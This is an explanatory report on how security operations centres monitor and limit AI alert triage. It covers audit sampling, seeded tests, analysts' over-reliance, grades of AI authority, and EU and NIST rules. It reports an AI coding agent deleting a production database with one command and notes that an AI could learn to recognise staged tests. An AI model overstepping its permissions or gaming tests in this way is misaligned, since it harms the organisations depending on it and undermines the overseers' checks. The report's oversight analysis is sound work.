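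Auditors also miss some attacks. If they recognise 90%, the alarm set at five finds catches the fall 68% of the time instead of 76%. They may do much worse if they know that the AI considered an alert harmless. In Microsoft's phishing trial, unaided analysts recognised 83% of attacks, while analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict recognised 54%. At those rates, the alarm would catch the fall 61% of the time if auditors didn't see the AI's verdict, and 26% of the time if they did.

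A security operations centre should hide the AI's verdicts from its auditors. If the audit sample contains only alerts the AI closed, the auditors will still know the verdict, so the sample should also include alerts the AI flagged, and auditors shouldn't be able to tell the two apart.

Self-review made verdicts worse in the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, which is a reason not to rely on the AI to audit itself. A different model might be a better auditor, but people would have to check its work too.

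### What the audit costs

An audit that takes 17 hours a day would nearly double the work of a team that has 20 hours a day and needs all of them for the alerts the AI flags. Those 17 hours are only about 5% of the 313 hours the AI saves compared with reviewing every alert, but hardly any SOC would have reviewed every alert. If the team audited 10 alerts a day instead, it would find on average only about 0.6 missed attacks in 30 days, even if recall had fallen to 80%. A small SOC therefore can't learn much from a random audit on its own. Its supplier could pool the audits of many customers, though the average might hide a problem that affects only one of them.

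At the earlier prices of $20 for a review and $50,000 for a missed attack, an audit would pay for itself even without the warning it gives about recall, provided that the auditors found each attack before it had done most of its damage.

Expel says it audits its own SOC by checking a random sample of 20 alerts each day from about 500 that have gone to analysts. It sets the sample size with ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches of goods. An inspector completes a check sheet for each alert, and the day's work fails if the inspector finds more than four defects. Peters and Hencinski say these checks showed that analysts were investigating Amazon cloud alerts in different ways, which led the company to automate that work.

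This scheme is practical for finding common faults, such as skipped steps in an investigation, but it isn't designed to find rare ones. If one of each day's 500 alerts were a wrongly closed attack, the sample would include one about every 25 days, and a single defect would not fail the inspection. If a SOC audited its AI this way, the AI could miss an attack every day and still pass every inspection.

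### Sampling by confidence

Auditors can find more attacks for the same effort by concentrating on the closed alerts the AI is least sure about. In the earlier example, 382 of the 1,882 closed alerts each had about a 0.22% chance of being an attack, and the other 1,500 each had a 0.01% chance. If auditors took all 100 alerts they check each day from the 382 less certain alerts, they would find an attack about every 4.5 days instead of every 19.

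If they audited only the doubtful alerts, they would learn nothing about the other 1,500. They would miss it if attackers adopted a method that the AI confidently classified as harmless. It would be better to review, say, 80 doubtful alerts and 20 that the AI classified confidently.

This sample is biased, because it contains too many doubtful alerts. Auditors would find attacks in about 0.18% of the alerts they reviewed, although only 0.053% of all closed alerts are attacks. The SOC can correct for this by giving each group its proper weight:

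missed attacks per day = 382 × (share of attacks in the doubtful sample) + 1,500 × (share of attacks in the confident sample)

The next table gives the average number of finds in 30 days.

| | Among doubtful alerts | Among confident alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall still 95% | 5.3 | 0.06 |
| Recall 80%, all the extra misses doubtful | 24 | 0.06 |
| Recall 80%, all the extra misses confident | 5.3 | 1.3 |

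The SOC would almost certainly notice 24 finds. A decline among the confident alerts is harder to see, but finds there are normally so rare that the SOC could treat a single one as an alarm. That would catch the decline about 72% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. The weighted estimate would be very unstable, though, because each find among the confident alerts adds 2.5 missed attacks a day to it.

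Stratified sampling, which divides examples into groups and weights the results, works well for other rare events. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested it on a system that picks out paragraphs about wages. Using ten groups reduced the variation in estimated recall from 0.034 to 0.014 across 1,000 repeated samples. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes a method that also uses earlier labels to choose each new batch of examples. Nobody was trying to fool the wage classifier, but an attacker has a reason to make malicious activity fall into the group that auditors sample least.

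### Seeded attacks

The SOC can also run seeded tests, in which it replays recorded attacks or stages harmless copies of them and counts how many the AI flags. Out of 50 seeded attacks, an AI with 95% recall misses 2.5 on average, and an AI with 80% recall misses 10. If the SOC raises an alarm at seven misses, it detects a drop from 95% to 80% recall about 90% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Analysts would spend at most about 8 hours on the 50 alerts, compared with 500 hours for the month-long audit, although somebody also has to prepare the attacks.

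A SOC can stage only the attacks it knows about, so its AI may still flag 95% of these tests after real attackers have switched to a technique the AI does not recognise. Staged attacks can also be unrealistically easy to spot, for example if they always come from the same test machine. If the SOC lets them into the training data, the AI may learn to recognise the tests.

Seeded tests are therefore best for detecting failures quickly, such as those caused by a supplier changing the language model. They do not measure recall on real attacks, so a SOC still needs random audits. These audits could be smaller because the seeded tests would catch sudden failures.

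### Late discoveries and drills

The SOC learns of some missed attacks when a customer complains or a ransom note appears. Investigators can then trace the attacker's steps and check whether the AI closed a related alert. These cases are valuable because they are real attacks that the AI missed. The SOC can correct their labels, search for similar closed alerts, and add copies of the attacks to its seeded tests.

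Late discoveries of intrusions that the model missed are a poor measure of its performance. Some intruders go undetected for months, and an attacker who quietly copies data and leaves may never be counted. A security operations centre (SOC) with few late discoveries may therefore have a good model or attackers who are hard to detect.

A drill without the AI tests the team's own skill. Analysts work through a set of alerts, including some known attacks, with the AI's verdicts hidden. If they miss more attacks than they did two years ago, they may have lost skill, provided the two sets were equally hard. A drill also shows what the team would do if the AI became unavailable. With 20 hours of analyst time a day, the team could review only 120 of the 2,000 alerts, so it would need to have decided beforehand which ones to read first. The AI can keep working in the background so that the drill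 does not expose the organisation to a real attack.

### Monitoring the analysts

A SOC that relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes should also check whether they do. Many systems already record how often analysts agree with the AI, but a high agreement rate doesn't by itself show that analysts are catching mistakes. In the worked example, an analyst who reviewed 1,000 of the AI's closures and judged every one correctly would agree with about 99.95% of them, while one who approved them all unread would agree with 100%. More than half the time, the 1,000 closures would include no attacks, and the two analysts would have identical records.

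Frequent agreement between analysts and the AI can even be a bad sign. Of the 118 alerts the AI flags each day, 99 are harmless, so a good analyst should overrule it on most of them. An analyst who agreed with 95% of the flags would be passing on mostly false alarms.

The override rate, the share of the AI's verdicts that analysts reject, is hard to interpret on its own. If it fell from 14% to 2%, analysts might have learned that the AI was usually right, or they might have stopped checking its verdicts. It is more informative to record whether analysts make verdicts more or less alarming, and to review a sample of their changes. In the university security operations centre that Banstola and colleagues studied, nearly all the changes made a verdict less alarming, and reviewing a sample would help estimate how many were justified.

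Planting wrong verdicts is the best way to tell careful agreement from rubber-stamping. The SOC takes cases with known answers, attaches a wrong "harmless" verdict to some of them, and mixes them into the normal work. Other analysts judge the same cases without a verdict, for comparison. Suppose ten analysts judge ten cases each, half with the wrong verdict and half without any. If they miss 46% of the first group and 17% of the second, as in Microsoft's trial, over-reliance is the difference, 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 12 to 46. That is enough to show that the team relies too much on the model, but far too little to judge any one analyst, who would have seen only five wrong verdicts.

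This test takes about 17 hours in total. It probably understates over-reliance, because analysts who expect planted mistakes may check more carefully. A SOC might welcome the extra care, but it should then keep running the tests. The test also needs a senior analyst who knows which cases are planted and can stop the others from isolating a computer because of one.

Time per review is easy to record but hard to interpret. An analyst who closes an alert in eight seconds has probably not opened the logs, unless it is the fortieth copy of an alert they already understand. Comparing how long an analyst spends on easy and difficult cases is more useful than setting a minimum time. The aided analysts in Microsoft's trial spent extra time on the malicious emails, so they were at least giving some cases more attention than others, unlike an analyst who spends eight seconds on everything. If the whole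 team's review times fall whenever the queue grows, the SOC probably has too few analysts rather than careless ones. Managers should also avoid making review time a target, since analysts could meet it by leaving the alert open while they do something else.

### Exchange Online and the missing mail

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, uses machine learning to filter spam and phishing. On 22 April 2025 it began warning users about harmless Adobe links. According to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft said two days later that it had improved the model's logic to prevent a recurrence. Less than a day after that, the service began marking legitimate Gmail messages as spam, though the timing alone does not establish that the two events were connected. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*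 quotes Microsoft as saying that the model had misclassified legitimate messages because they resembled those in spam attacks, which is almost the same explanation it gave for the Adobe failure.

The filter was also overconfident. In *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, a post on Microsoft's customer forum, janakkhadka (2025) reported that legitimate messages were being labelled "High Confidence Phish", and that the same message could reach one recipient and not another. According to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025), Microsoft announced on 1 May that it had restored the previous version of the model.

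Running the old and new models in parallel would probably have caught the Gmail failure before any customer lost a message. Suppose the old model blocks 2% of Gmail messages and the new one blocks 10%. In a test on 1,000 messages, the new model would block about 100 and the old one about 20. Microsoft could collect that many messages almost immediately because Gmail is such a common sender. Tracking how much mail the filter blocked from each large sender would have shown the same jump soon after release. An audit of delivered mail would not have helped, because the mistakes were all in the blocked mail.

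A longer failure in February 2026 looked similar to customers, but it was not a machine-learning error. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) preliminarily attributes it to an updated rule for web addresses that quarantined legitimate mail. The incident lasted from 5 to 12 February, including the time Microsoft took to release the last quarantined messages. The same checks would have helped, since rules and models both affect which messages get through.

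These were false alarms, which people notice, yet the Gmail and February failures each lasted about a week. A change that let in more phishing would have drawn far fewer complaints from customers. BornCity reports that administrators could work around the faulty filter by creating rules to let Gmail messages through. Any administrator who forgot to remove such a rule afterwards would have left a way in for phishing from Gmail accounts, much like the old exclusions in detection rules.

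### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike sells AI-based security software, but AI did not cause this failure. The update contained hand-written patterns for spotting suspicious behaviour, which the company describes as separate from its AI.

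CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a missing value. A type of pattern introduced that February had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first patterns all used a wildcard in the 21st field, so the software never had to read a 21st value. One of the patterns released on 19 July specified something other than a wildcard in that field. The program that checked new patterns approved it because it was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values. When the software on customers' computers tried to read the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

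Past success had made CrowdStrike too confident. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the patterns because an earlier stress test had passed, previous patterns had worked, and it trusted the checking program. None of these had tested the 21st field. This is the same mistake as trusting a high agreement rate. The record was perfect because the case that mattered had not yet come up.

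A staged release would almost certainly have limited the damage. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, but it did not stage pattern updates. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the computers that later crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million, and the crashes would have been obvious within minutes. A test with a specific value in every field would have prevented the failure. CrowdStrike has since added this test and now releases pattern updates in stages.

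The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this helped only the computers that had not yet received it. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows sensors to be back online.

These updates are meant to protect customers quickly from new attack methods, but releasing them in stages delays that protection for everyone outside the test group. CrowdStrike's new process also monitors each group for spikes in false alarms, so it might catch a failure like the one at Exchange Online. It would be much less likely to catch an update that stopped the software from detecting an attack method, because computers would keep running and false alarms might even fall. To find out, the company would have to run that attack as a test on some of the first computers to receive the update.

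## Which actions AI may take without approval

A wrong verdict does little harm in a report for an analyst, but it can do a great deal if software acts on it, for example by disconnecting a server that customers depend on. A SOC has to decide, for each kind of action, how much its AI may do without a person's approval.

### Four grades of authority

An AI system can have one of four grades of authority over an action:

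1. It advises, and a person decides and acts.
2. It prepares the action and carries it out after a person approves.
3. It acts at once, while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action.
4. It acts alone, and people find out afterwards or not at all.

Published scales are similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, adds a manual level below these. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a level above them, where an agent can pass some of its authority to other agents. Their vocabulary is less consistent. Ghanem uses "in the loop" for a person who approves each action, whereas *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for AI that carries out tasks itself and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. A supplier who promises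 to keep a human in the loop could mean either.

Ghanem chooses the grade by asking how much harm a wrong action would do, how easily people could undo it, whether they have time to review it first, whether anything independent of the AI can check the decision, and whether an attacker can influence what the AI reads. He considers reversibility the most important. Judged this way, four common actions deserve quite different treatment:

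| Action | If it is a mistake | Undoing it takes | Highest reasonable grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | An attacker carries on unseen | Seconds, once somebody notices | Acts alone, for some types of alert and with audits |
| Isolate a laptop | One employee stops work | Minutes | Acts while a person can stop it |
| Lock an administrator's account | Repairs stop, perhaps including the response to an attack | Minutes, if another administrator is available | Acts while a person can stop it |
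| Shut a production server | Customers lose a service | Hours | Acts after approval |

Some of these placements are debatable. Ghanem would let software isolate a production server without approval if the organisation had tested automatic restoration. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that isolating one machine needs little or no approval, but that an AI's authority should narrow when an action changes who has access to what. That suggests requiring approval before locking an administrator's account. Microsoft's security software, by contrast, can suspend user accounts automatically.

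Whatever grade a SOC chooses, it has to enforce that grade outside the model. Slankamenac points out that an agent will probably follow an instruction not to disable privileged accounts, but that if the limit matters, the agent should not have permission to disable them without an approval step.

### How much authority SOCs grant

Most of the evidence on current practice comes from vendor surveys. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of security professionals said AI in their SOC could act independently, including taking some actions to fix a problem, while 70% said it acted with human approval and 13% said it only made recommendations. In a survey of 534 leaders by the startup Strike48, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, a much higher share, 30%, let their agents act with high or full autonomy. Another 23% let them act within defined boundaries, and 47% had people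 carry out or pre-approve every action. Securonix's *Human-Governed AI Emerges as the Preferred Model for UK Security Operations* (2026) reports that 13% of 250 British respondents used fully autonomous AI without approval, the lowest share in the four countries surveyed.

Part of the gap may come from who answered the surveys. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Strike48 surveyed only leaders. Analysts work with the tools every day, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth.

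Security staff also seem unsure how much autonomy AI should have. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 37% of practitioners were confident in AI making incident response decisions without human involvement, and the same share were confident in AI triage. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI investigation software.

These figures probably understate how much AI does alone, because they only weakly reflect the closing of alerts. Darktrace's highest category mentions actions that fix a problem, so a SOC whose AI closed most alerts without a person reading them, but needed approval to isolate a computer, could honestly choose the next category down.

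### When acting at once beats waiting

Suppose an AI thinks a computer is under attack and could isolate it now or wait for a person to review the alert. Write p for the probability of an attack, D for the loss that waiting causes if the attack is real, and C for the cost of acting when it is not. Acting at once is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected loss from waiting and the right side is the expected cost of a wrong action. A person reviews the alert either way, before the action or after it, so the cost of review cancels out. Solving for p gives

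p > C / (C + D)

Here are three of the actions with invented costs:

| Action | Loss from waiting | Cost of a wrong action | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $20,000 | $500 | 2.4% |
| Lock an administrator's account | $100,000 | $5,000 | 4.8% |
| Shut a production server | $20,000 | $100,000 | 83% |

The software should isolate the laptop even if the alert is very probably false, but should shut down the server only if the alert is fairly certain to be real. The administrator's account shows how Microsoft and Slankamenac could both be partly right. Locking it by mistake costs ten times as much as isolating a laptop, but an intruder with an administrator's powers can also do far more damage while the software waits for approval. If waiting cost only $20,000 here too, the threshold would rise to 20%.

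The loss from waiting grows with the wait. If a 30-minute wait leads to a $20,000 loss, having an on-call analyst who could answer in 3 minutes might reduce the loss to about $2,000. The threshold would then be 20% for the laptop and 98% for the server. A SOC that can get approvals quickly therefore has much less reason to let AI act without them.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the review is correct. Suppose instead that reviewers err as often as the analysts who saw an AI's verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial, where they rejected 12% of correct "malicious" verdicts and accepted 54% of wrong ones. Waiting would then prevent only 46% of wrong actions. Acting early would help with only 88% of attacks, because reviewers would mistakenly undo the action in the rest. The threshold for the server becomes

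(0.46 × 100,000) / (0.46 × 100,000 + 0.88 × 20,000) = 72%

so fallible reviewers make waiting less attractive. If they approved everything, waiting would cause delay and prevent no mistakes, and the AI might as well act at once.

It also assumes that the action stops the attack. If isolation prevents only half the loss, perhaps because the intruder has already reached a second machine, the thresholds rise to 4.8% for the laptop and 91% for the server. Microsoft describes an attack in which its software automatically blocked an administrator's account that the intruder was using. The block may well have helped, but the intruder then tried to reset the passwords of that account and others, and to extract credentials from a backup device.

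The third assumption is that the AI's confidence is calibrated. In the earlier example of an overconfident AI, only 50% of the alerts it scored at 90% were attacks. On average, shutting down the server at once would save $8,000 per alert if 90% were attacks, but would lose $40,000 if only 50% were. The same error would not change the laptop decision, since 50% is still far above the 2.4% threshold. The AI's confidence can therefore be much less reliable for cheap, reversible actions than for expensive ones.

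The formula also assumes that a mistake costs the same no matter how many others occur. In the first worked example, 16% of the 118 alerts the AI flagged each day were attacks, well above the threshold for isolating a laptop. If every alert concerned a different laptop, isolating them all would cut off 99 employees a day unnecessarily. At $500 each, this would still be cheaper than letting 19 attacks run. But a help desk that can handle five such calls a day could not handle 99, so each mistake would cost far more than $500.

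Slankamenac suggests that an organisation's leaders might accept that one or two percent of automatic actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand, but here 84% would be mistakes. Limiting the number of automatic isolations per hour would help to narrow that gap, and would also restrict an attacker who set off false alerts to shut employees out. Ghanem recommends such limits as part of an "action envelope", a set of bounds that a responsible person approves in advance. The software may act at once within those bounds.

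### How reversible an action really is

Microsoft describes an automatic isolation feature, still in preview, that limits the harm from mistakes. It isolates only devices involved in the incident, for a limited time, and leaves them connected to the security services that analysts need. Staff can release a device at any time. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, they can also re-enable a suspended account from the console that lists the automatic actions.

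Reversing an action requires someone who still has access. In April 2025, a new feature in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that manages employees' accounts, wrongly locked people out at many organisations. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* explains that the feature checks whether employees' passwords have leaked, and that it flagged legitimate users as high risk. Microsoft blamed errors in how it had logged internal tokens. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that some administrators suspected a false alarm because the affected accounts had unique passwords, but Microsoft gave customers differing explanations.

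One of the blocked accounts belonged to an administrator, who described this in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). If software locks the only administrator's account, nobody in the organisation can unlock the others. A SOC that lets software lock such accounts should first ensure that a second administrator can always get in. The reports describe a comparison with leaked passwords, so the mistake was probably not an AI's, but an AI with the same authority could cause the same harm.

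Undoing an action also may not undo its effects. On 19 May 2026, an automated system at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that runs other companies' software. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google restored access about 20 minutes after the first failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours because the disks, computers and network connections each had to recover separately. Railway's machines outside Google Cloud kept running, but customers could not reach them because the system that directed traffic to them depended on Google.

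The outage affected a platform with 3 million users, and at least one business customer made an emergency move to another provider, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Google has not publicly explained the suspension, which may have had nothing to do with AI or with detecting attacks. The case still illustrates why estimates of the harm from shutting down a production system should include the whole recovery, which here took more than 20 times as long as the 20 minutes needed to reverse the decision.

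Organisations can make some actions easier to reverse. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how an AI coding agent used a single command to delete a company's production database, hosted by Railway. Railway recovered the data and then changed its system so that customers could undo any such deletion for 48 hours. Software can sometimes reverse its own mistakes. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) explains that after an update on 30 April 2026, Defender began flagging legitimate DigiCert security certificates as malware, and some administrators said it had removed them. In *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, Hanspal (2026) said on DigiCert's behalf that a corrected update should restore them automatically.

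### Whether human approval makes AI action safe

The usual safeguard for riskier actions is to require approval. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The person has time to judge the action before the attack does its damage.
2. The person knows something relevant that the AI does not.
3. The person refuses when the AI is wrong.

If all three hold, approval stops the AI's mistakes without giving attackers much extra time.

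The person who must approve an action often does not have time. CrowdStrike found that attackers take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, and an alert can easily wait longer than that. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), Bromiley says the early stages of one intrusion, which are normally slow enough for defenders to catch up, left them very little time.

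Ghanem replies that people can decide beforehand, by approving a set of reversible actions, and then audit a sample afterwards. He predicts that when there are many actions, such audits will catch more mistakes than approving each one, because people who approve actions all day stop checking them. This is plausible, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis and nobody has tested it in his framework. An audit also finds a mistake only after the harm is done, which is acceptable for a laptop that spent an hour offline but too late for a production server.

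The premise that people know more than the AI is stronger, at least for production systems. Priyesh Bansal, who leads security products at the AI company Cerebras, told SC Media that an agent may correctly identify an anomaly but not understand the business consequences of acting on it. Even a sound fix often has to wait until engineers work out which other systems depend on the one being fixed.

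However, the person with this knowledge may not be the one approving the action. An analyst on a night shift may know no more about a server than what is in the AI's summary, so their approval adds little. The engineer who runs the server would know more, but may be asleep. The SOC can wait for the engineer, which delays the response, or accept the analyst's less informed approval, so it is difficult to satisfy the first two premises together. A list of critical systems and their owners would help, although the AI could read it too.

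People also do not reliably reject the AI's recommendations when they are wrong. In Swimlane's survey, reported by TechCentral.ie, only about half of respondents said they were more likely to trust their instincts than the AI when its recommendation conflicted with the evidence. Bromiley found that about two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. This shows that many teams accepted some bad guidance, but not how often they rejected it.

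When requests to shut down a server are rare, approvers probably take more care over them than over requests to label an email. Approval would also work better if approvers formed their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, which Ghanem makes a condition of this grade. With 50 requests a shift, though, they may well stop taking that care or forming their own view first.

Human approval catches some of an AI's mistakes. It is worth requiring for actions that are expensive, slow to undo and rare enough for people to consider properly, if the attack leaves time. For isolating laptops, it mostly adds delay. It cannot catch an AI's mistaken decision to do nothing, because there is then no action to approve.

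### Closing alerts automatically

When AI closes an alert as harmless and no person looks at it, no employee loses access and no service goes down. Automatic closure is therefore easy to permit, and many SOCs could justify it by pointing out that people do not read all the alerts anyway. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports a survey for Prophet Security in which 250 professionals said their organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a figure of 55% from a survey by Dropzone AI. Prophet Security and Dropzone AI both sell software that investigates alerts, and the gap between their figures suggests that neither is precise. But even a mediocre AI would be an improvement if nobody would otherwise look at the alerts.

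A second argument for automatic closure is that reviewers tend to agree with the AI. In the earlier example, a daily review of the closed alerts cost $37,640 and paid for itself if analysts had a 90% chance of catching the one $50,000 attack among them. But analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict in Microsoft's phishing trial recognised only 54% of attacks. At that rate, the review would prevent an average loss of $27,000 a day, which is less than the review costs. On these numbers, the SOC would do better to leave the AI's closures unreviewed and spend the money elsewhere.

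This argument is correct but incomplete, because the SOC could also hide the AI's verdict from reviewers. If they then recognised 83% of attacks, as unaided analysts did in the trial, they would prevent an average loss of $41,500, which would make review barely worthwhile.

The main argument against closing alerts automatically is that nobody is left to notice mistakes. In the Prophet survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated had later become a serious incident. The same could happen with alerts that an AI closes. Many SOCs would be slow to notice a pattern of such mistakes, because only 25% of practitioners in Bromiley's survey said they tracked the share of real threats that their AI caught.

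Leaving an alert unread has an advantage over closing it automatically, even if, as supporters of automatic closure can point out, analysts see neither. The unread alert stays on record as unread, so an analyst who later investigates the same computer knows that nobody has checked it. If the alert was closed automatically, the analyst finds a verdict, which may be reassuring and may also become a training label. Automatic closure can also extend to alerts that analysts would otherwise have read first, such as severe ones.

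Ghanem allows AI to enrich, de-duplicate and rank alerts on its own, since none of this changes the organisation's systems. Closing an alert doesn't change them either, but it doesn't fit his conditions for full autonomy well, because attackers can influence what the AI reads and often nothing independent of the AI checks its verdict.

A sensible compromise is to let an AI earn the authority one type of alert at a time. Vendors already recommend something like this. In Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an opinion piece promoting the vendor Exaforce, teams begin by approving each action and let the AI act alone once it has a good track record. How long that record needs to be depends on what a missed attack would cost. The next table combines the earlier break-even rule for a $20 review with the 95% upper limit of 3 / n for n reviews that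 find no attacks, assuming that reviewers recognise every attack they see:

| Loss from a missed attack | Close unread if the risk is below | Reviews needed, with no attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| $10,220 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| $50,000 | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| $500,000 | 0.004% | 75,000 |

At 10 minutes each, 1,500 reviews take about 250 hours, which a medium-sized SOC could manage over a few months for a common type of alert, such as reported phishing emails. For alerts about administrators' accounts or critical servers, where a missed attack could easily cost $500,000, the 75,000 reviews needed would take 12,500 hours. Hardly any SOC could collect enough evidence to justify letting AI close those alerts unread.

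## What standards and laws require

SOCs mostly decide for themselves whether to audit the alerts their AI closes, or to plant wrong verdicts to see whether analysts catch them. Three European laws come closest to requiring such checks. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. NIS2, a directive from 2022, obliges hospitals, energy companies and many other organisations to manage cyber risk and report serious incidents. DORA, a regulation from the same year, places similar duties on banks, insurers and other financial firms.

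The main American standards are voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) covers AI of every kind. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its "Defend" strand is about using AI for defence, and the table covers that strand's entries on detecting and responding to attacks.

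| Text | Force | Calibrated confidence | Monitoring after deployment | Over-reliance | Limit on wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but suppliers must declare accuracy | Yes | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it | Supplier sets its own |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | No | Only as part of checking security measures in general | No | None |
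| DORA | Binding on financial firms | No | Regular tests of detection | No | None |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | No | Yes | Measures of accuracy should consider people and AI together | Organisation documents its own risk tolerance |
| Cyber AI Profile, "Defend" | Voluntary draft | No, but staff should get confidence scores | Yes | Human review, with no test of the reviewers | None |

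None of these texts sets a numerical limit, and rightly so. Under the earlier break-even rule, the acceptable risk in alerts closed unread depends on the cost of a missed attack, so a single legal limit would be far too strict for some organisations and too lax for others. Article 9 of the AI Act takes a sensible middle course by requiring suppliers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds they set beforehand.

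### The AI Act and its exception for cybersecurity

The AI Act is the only one of the three laws that mentions over-reliance on AI. Under Article 14, a supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, overriding it and stopping it. The supplier must also enable these people to remain aware that they may over-rely on the system's output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

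Awareness may do little to prevent over-reliance, since the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial knew the agent's error rates and still over-relied on it. A supplier could arguably satisfy this part of the article with a warning in the manual. But the article also requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could treat evidence of rubber-stamping as a sign that the design had failed. The article does not require anyone to collect that evidence.

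Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and suppliers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions. The choice of metric matters because a program that closes every alert unread can beat a useful AI on accuracy. A hospital or bank could learn much more from the recall and false-positive rate, which it could combine with its own base rate. The same article requires suppliers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs. A similar problem arises when wrongly closed alerts become training labels.

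Article 72 also requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires the customer to monitor the system in use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is longer than the 122-day median that Mandiant reported for espionage cases, so investigators could often look up the AI's output from when the intruder first set off an alert.

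These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that would explain what words like "appropriate" mean were not ready.

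Even then, the duties will not apply to most SOC tools. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 describes safety components as those that directly protect physical infrastructure, or people's health and property, and excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding, but this one is clear, and courts would probably follow it. An AI that triages security alerts for a power company is therefore unlikely to be high-risk.

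The exception fits badly with what the tools can now do, because an AI that wrongly shuts down a water company's control server could interrupt the supply just as a faulty safety component could. One argument for the exception is that NIS2 already regulates these companies' security, and another is that extra paperwork could delay better defences. The word "solely" may also prevent the worst cases, since a supplier could hardly rely on the exception for a tool that also operates pumps.

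A security tool could also become high-risk if it is used to evaluate employees. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Software that flags unusual logins to catch intruders probably falls outside this. But if an employer used those flags to decide whom to discipline, the tool could become high-risk, and the employer would then take on the supplier's duties under Article 25.

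### Deadlines that start when somebody notices

NIS2 and DORA already apply, and they set strict deadlines for reporting incidents. The DORA deadlines come from a supplementary regulation of 2025.

| | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
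| Fuller report | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice |
| Final report | One month after the fuller report | One month after the fuller report |

AI can help an organisation meet these deadlines by writing summaries, the task on which Copilot saved professionals the most time in Microsoft's trial. But meeting the deadlines does not show how well the AI detects attacks, because the deadlines run only from when the organisation learns of an attack.

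NIS2 reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an attack. The early warning is due within 24 hours and the fuller report within 72. Suppose an attacker breaks into a company at 02:00 on Monday, the AI closes the only alert three minutes later, and staff discover the attack at 08:00 on Thursday, when files stop opening. If the company sends the early warning by 08:00 on Friday and the fuller report by 08:00 on Sunday, it has reported on time, although the attacker had 78 hours to work undisturbed. Another company that detected the same attack within five minutes but sent its early warning 25 hours later would have broken the rule.

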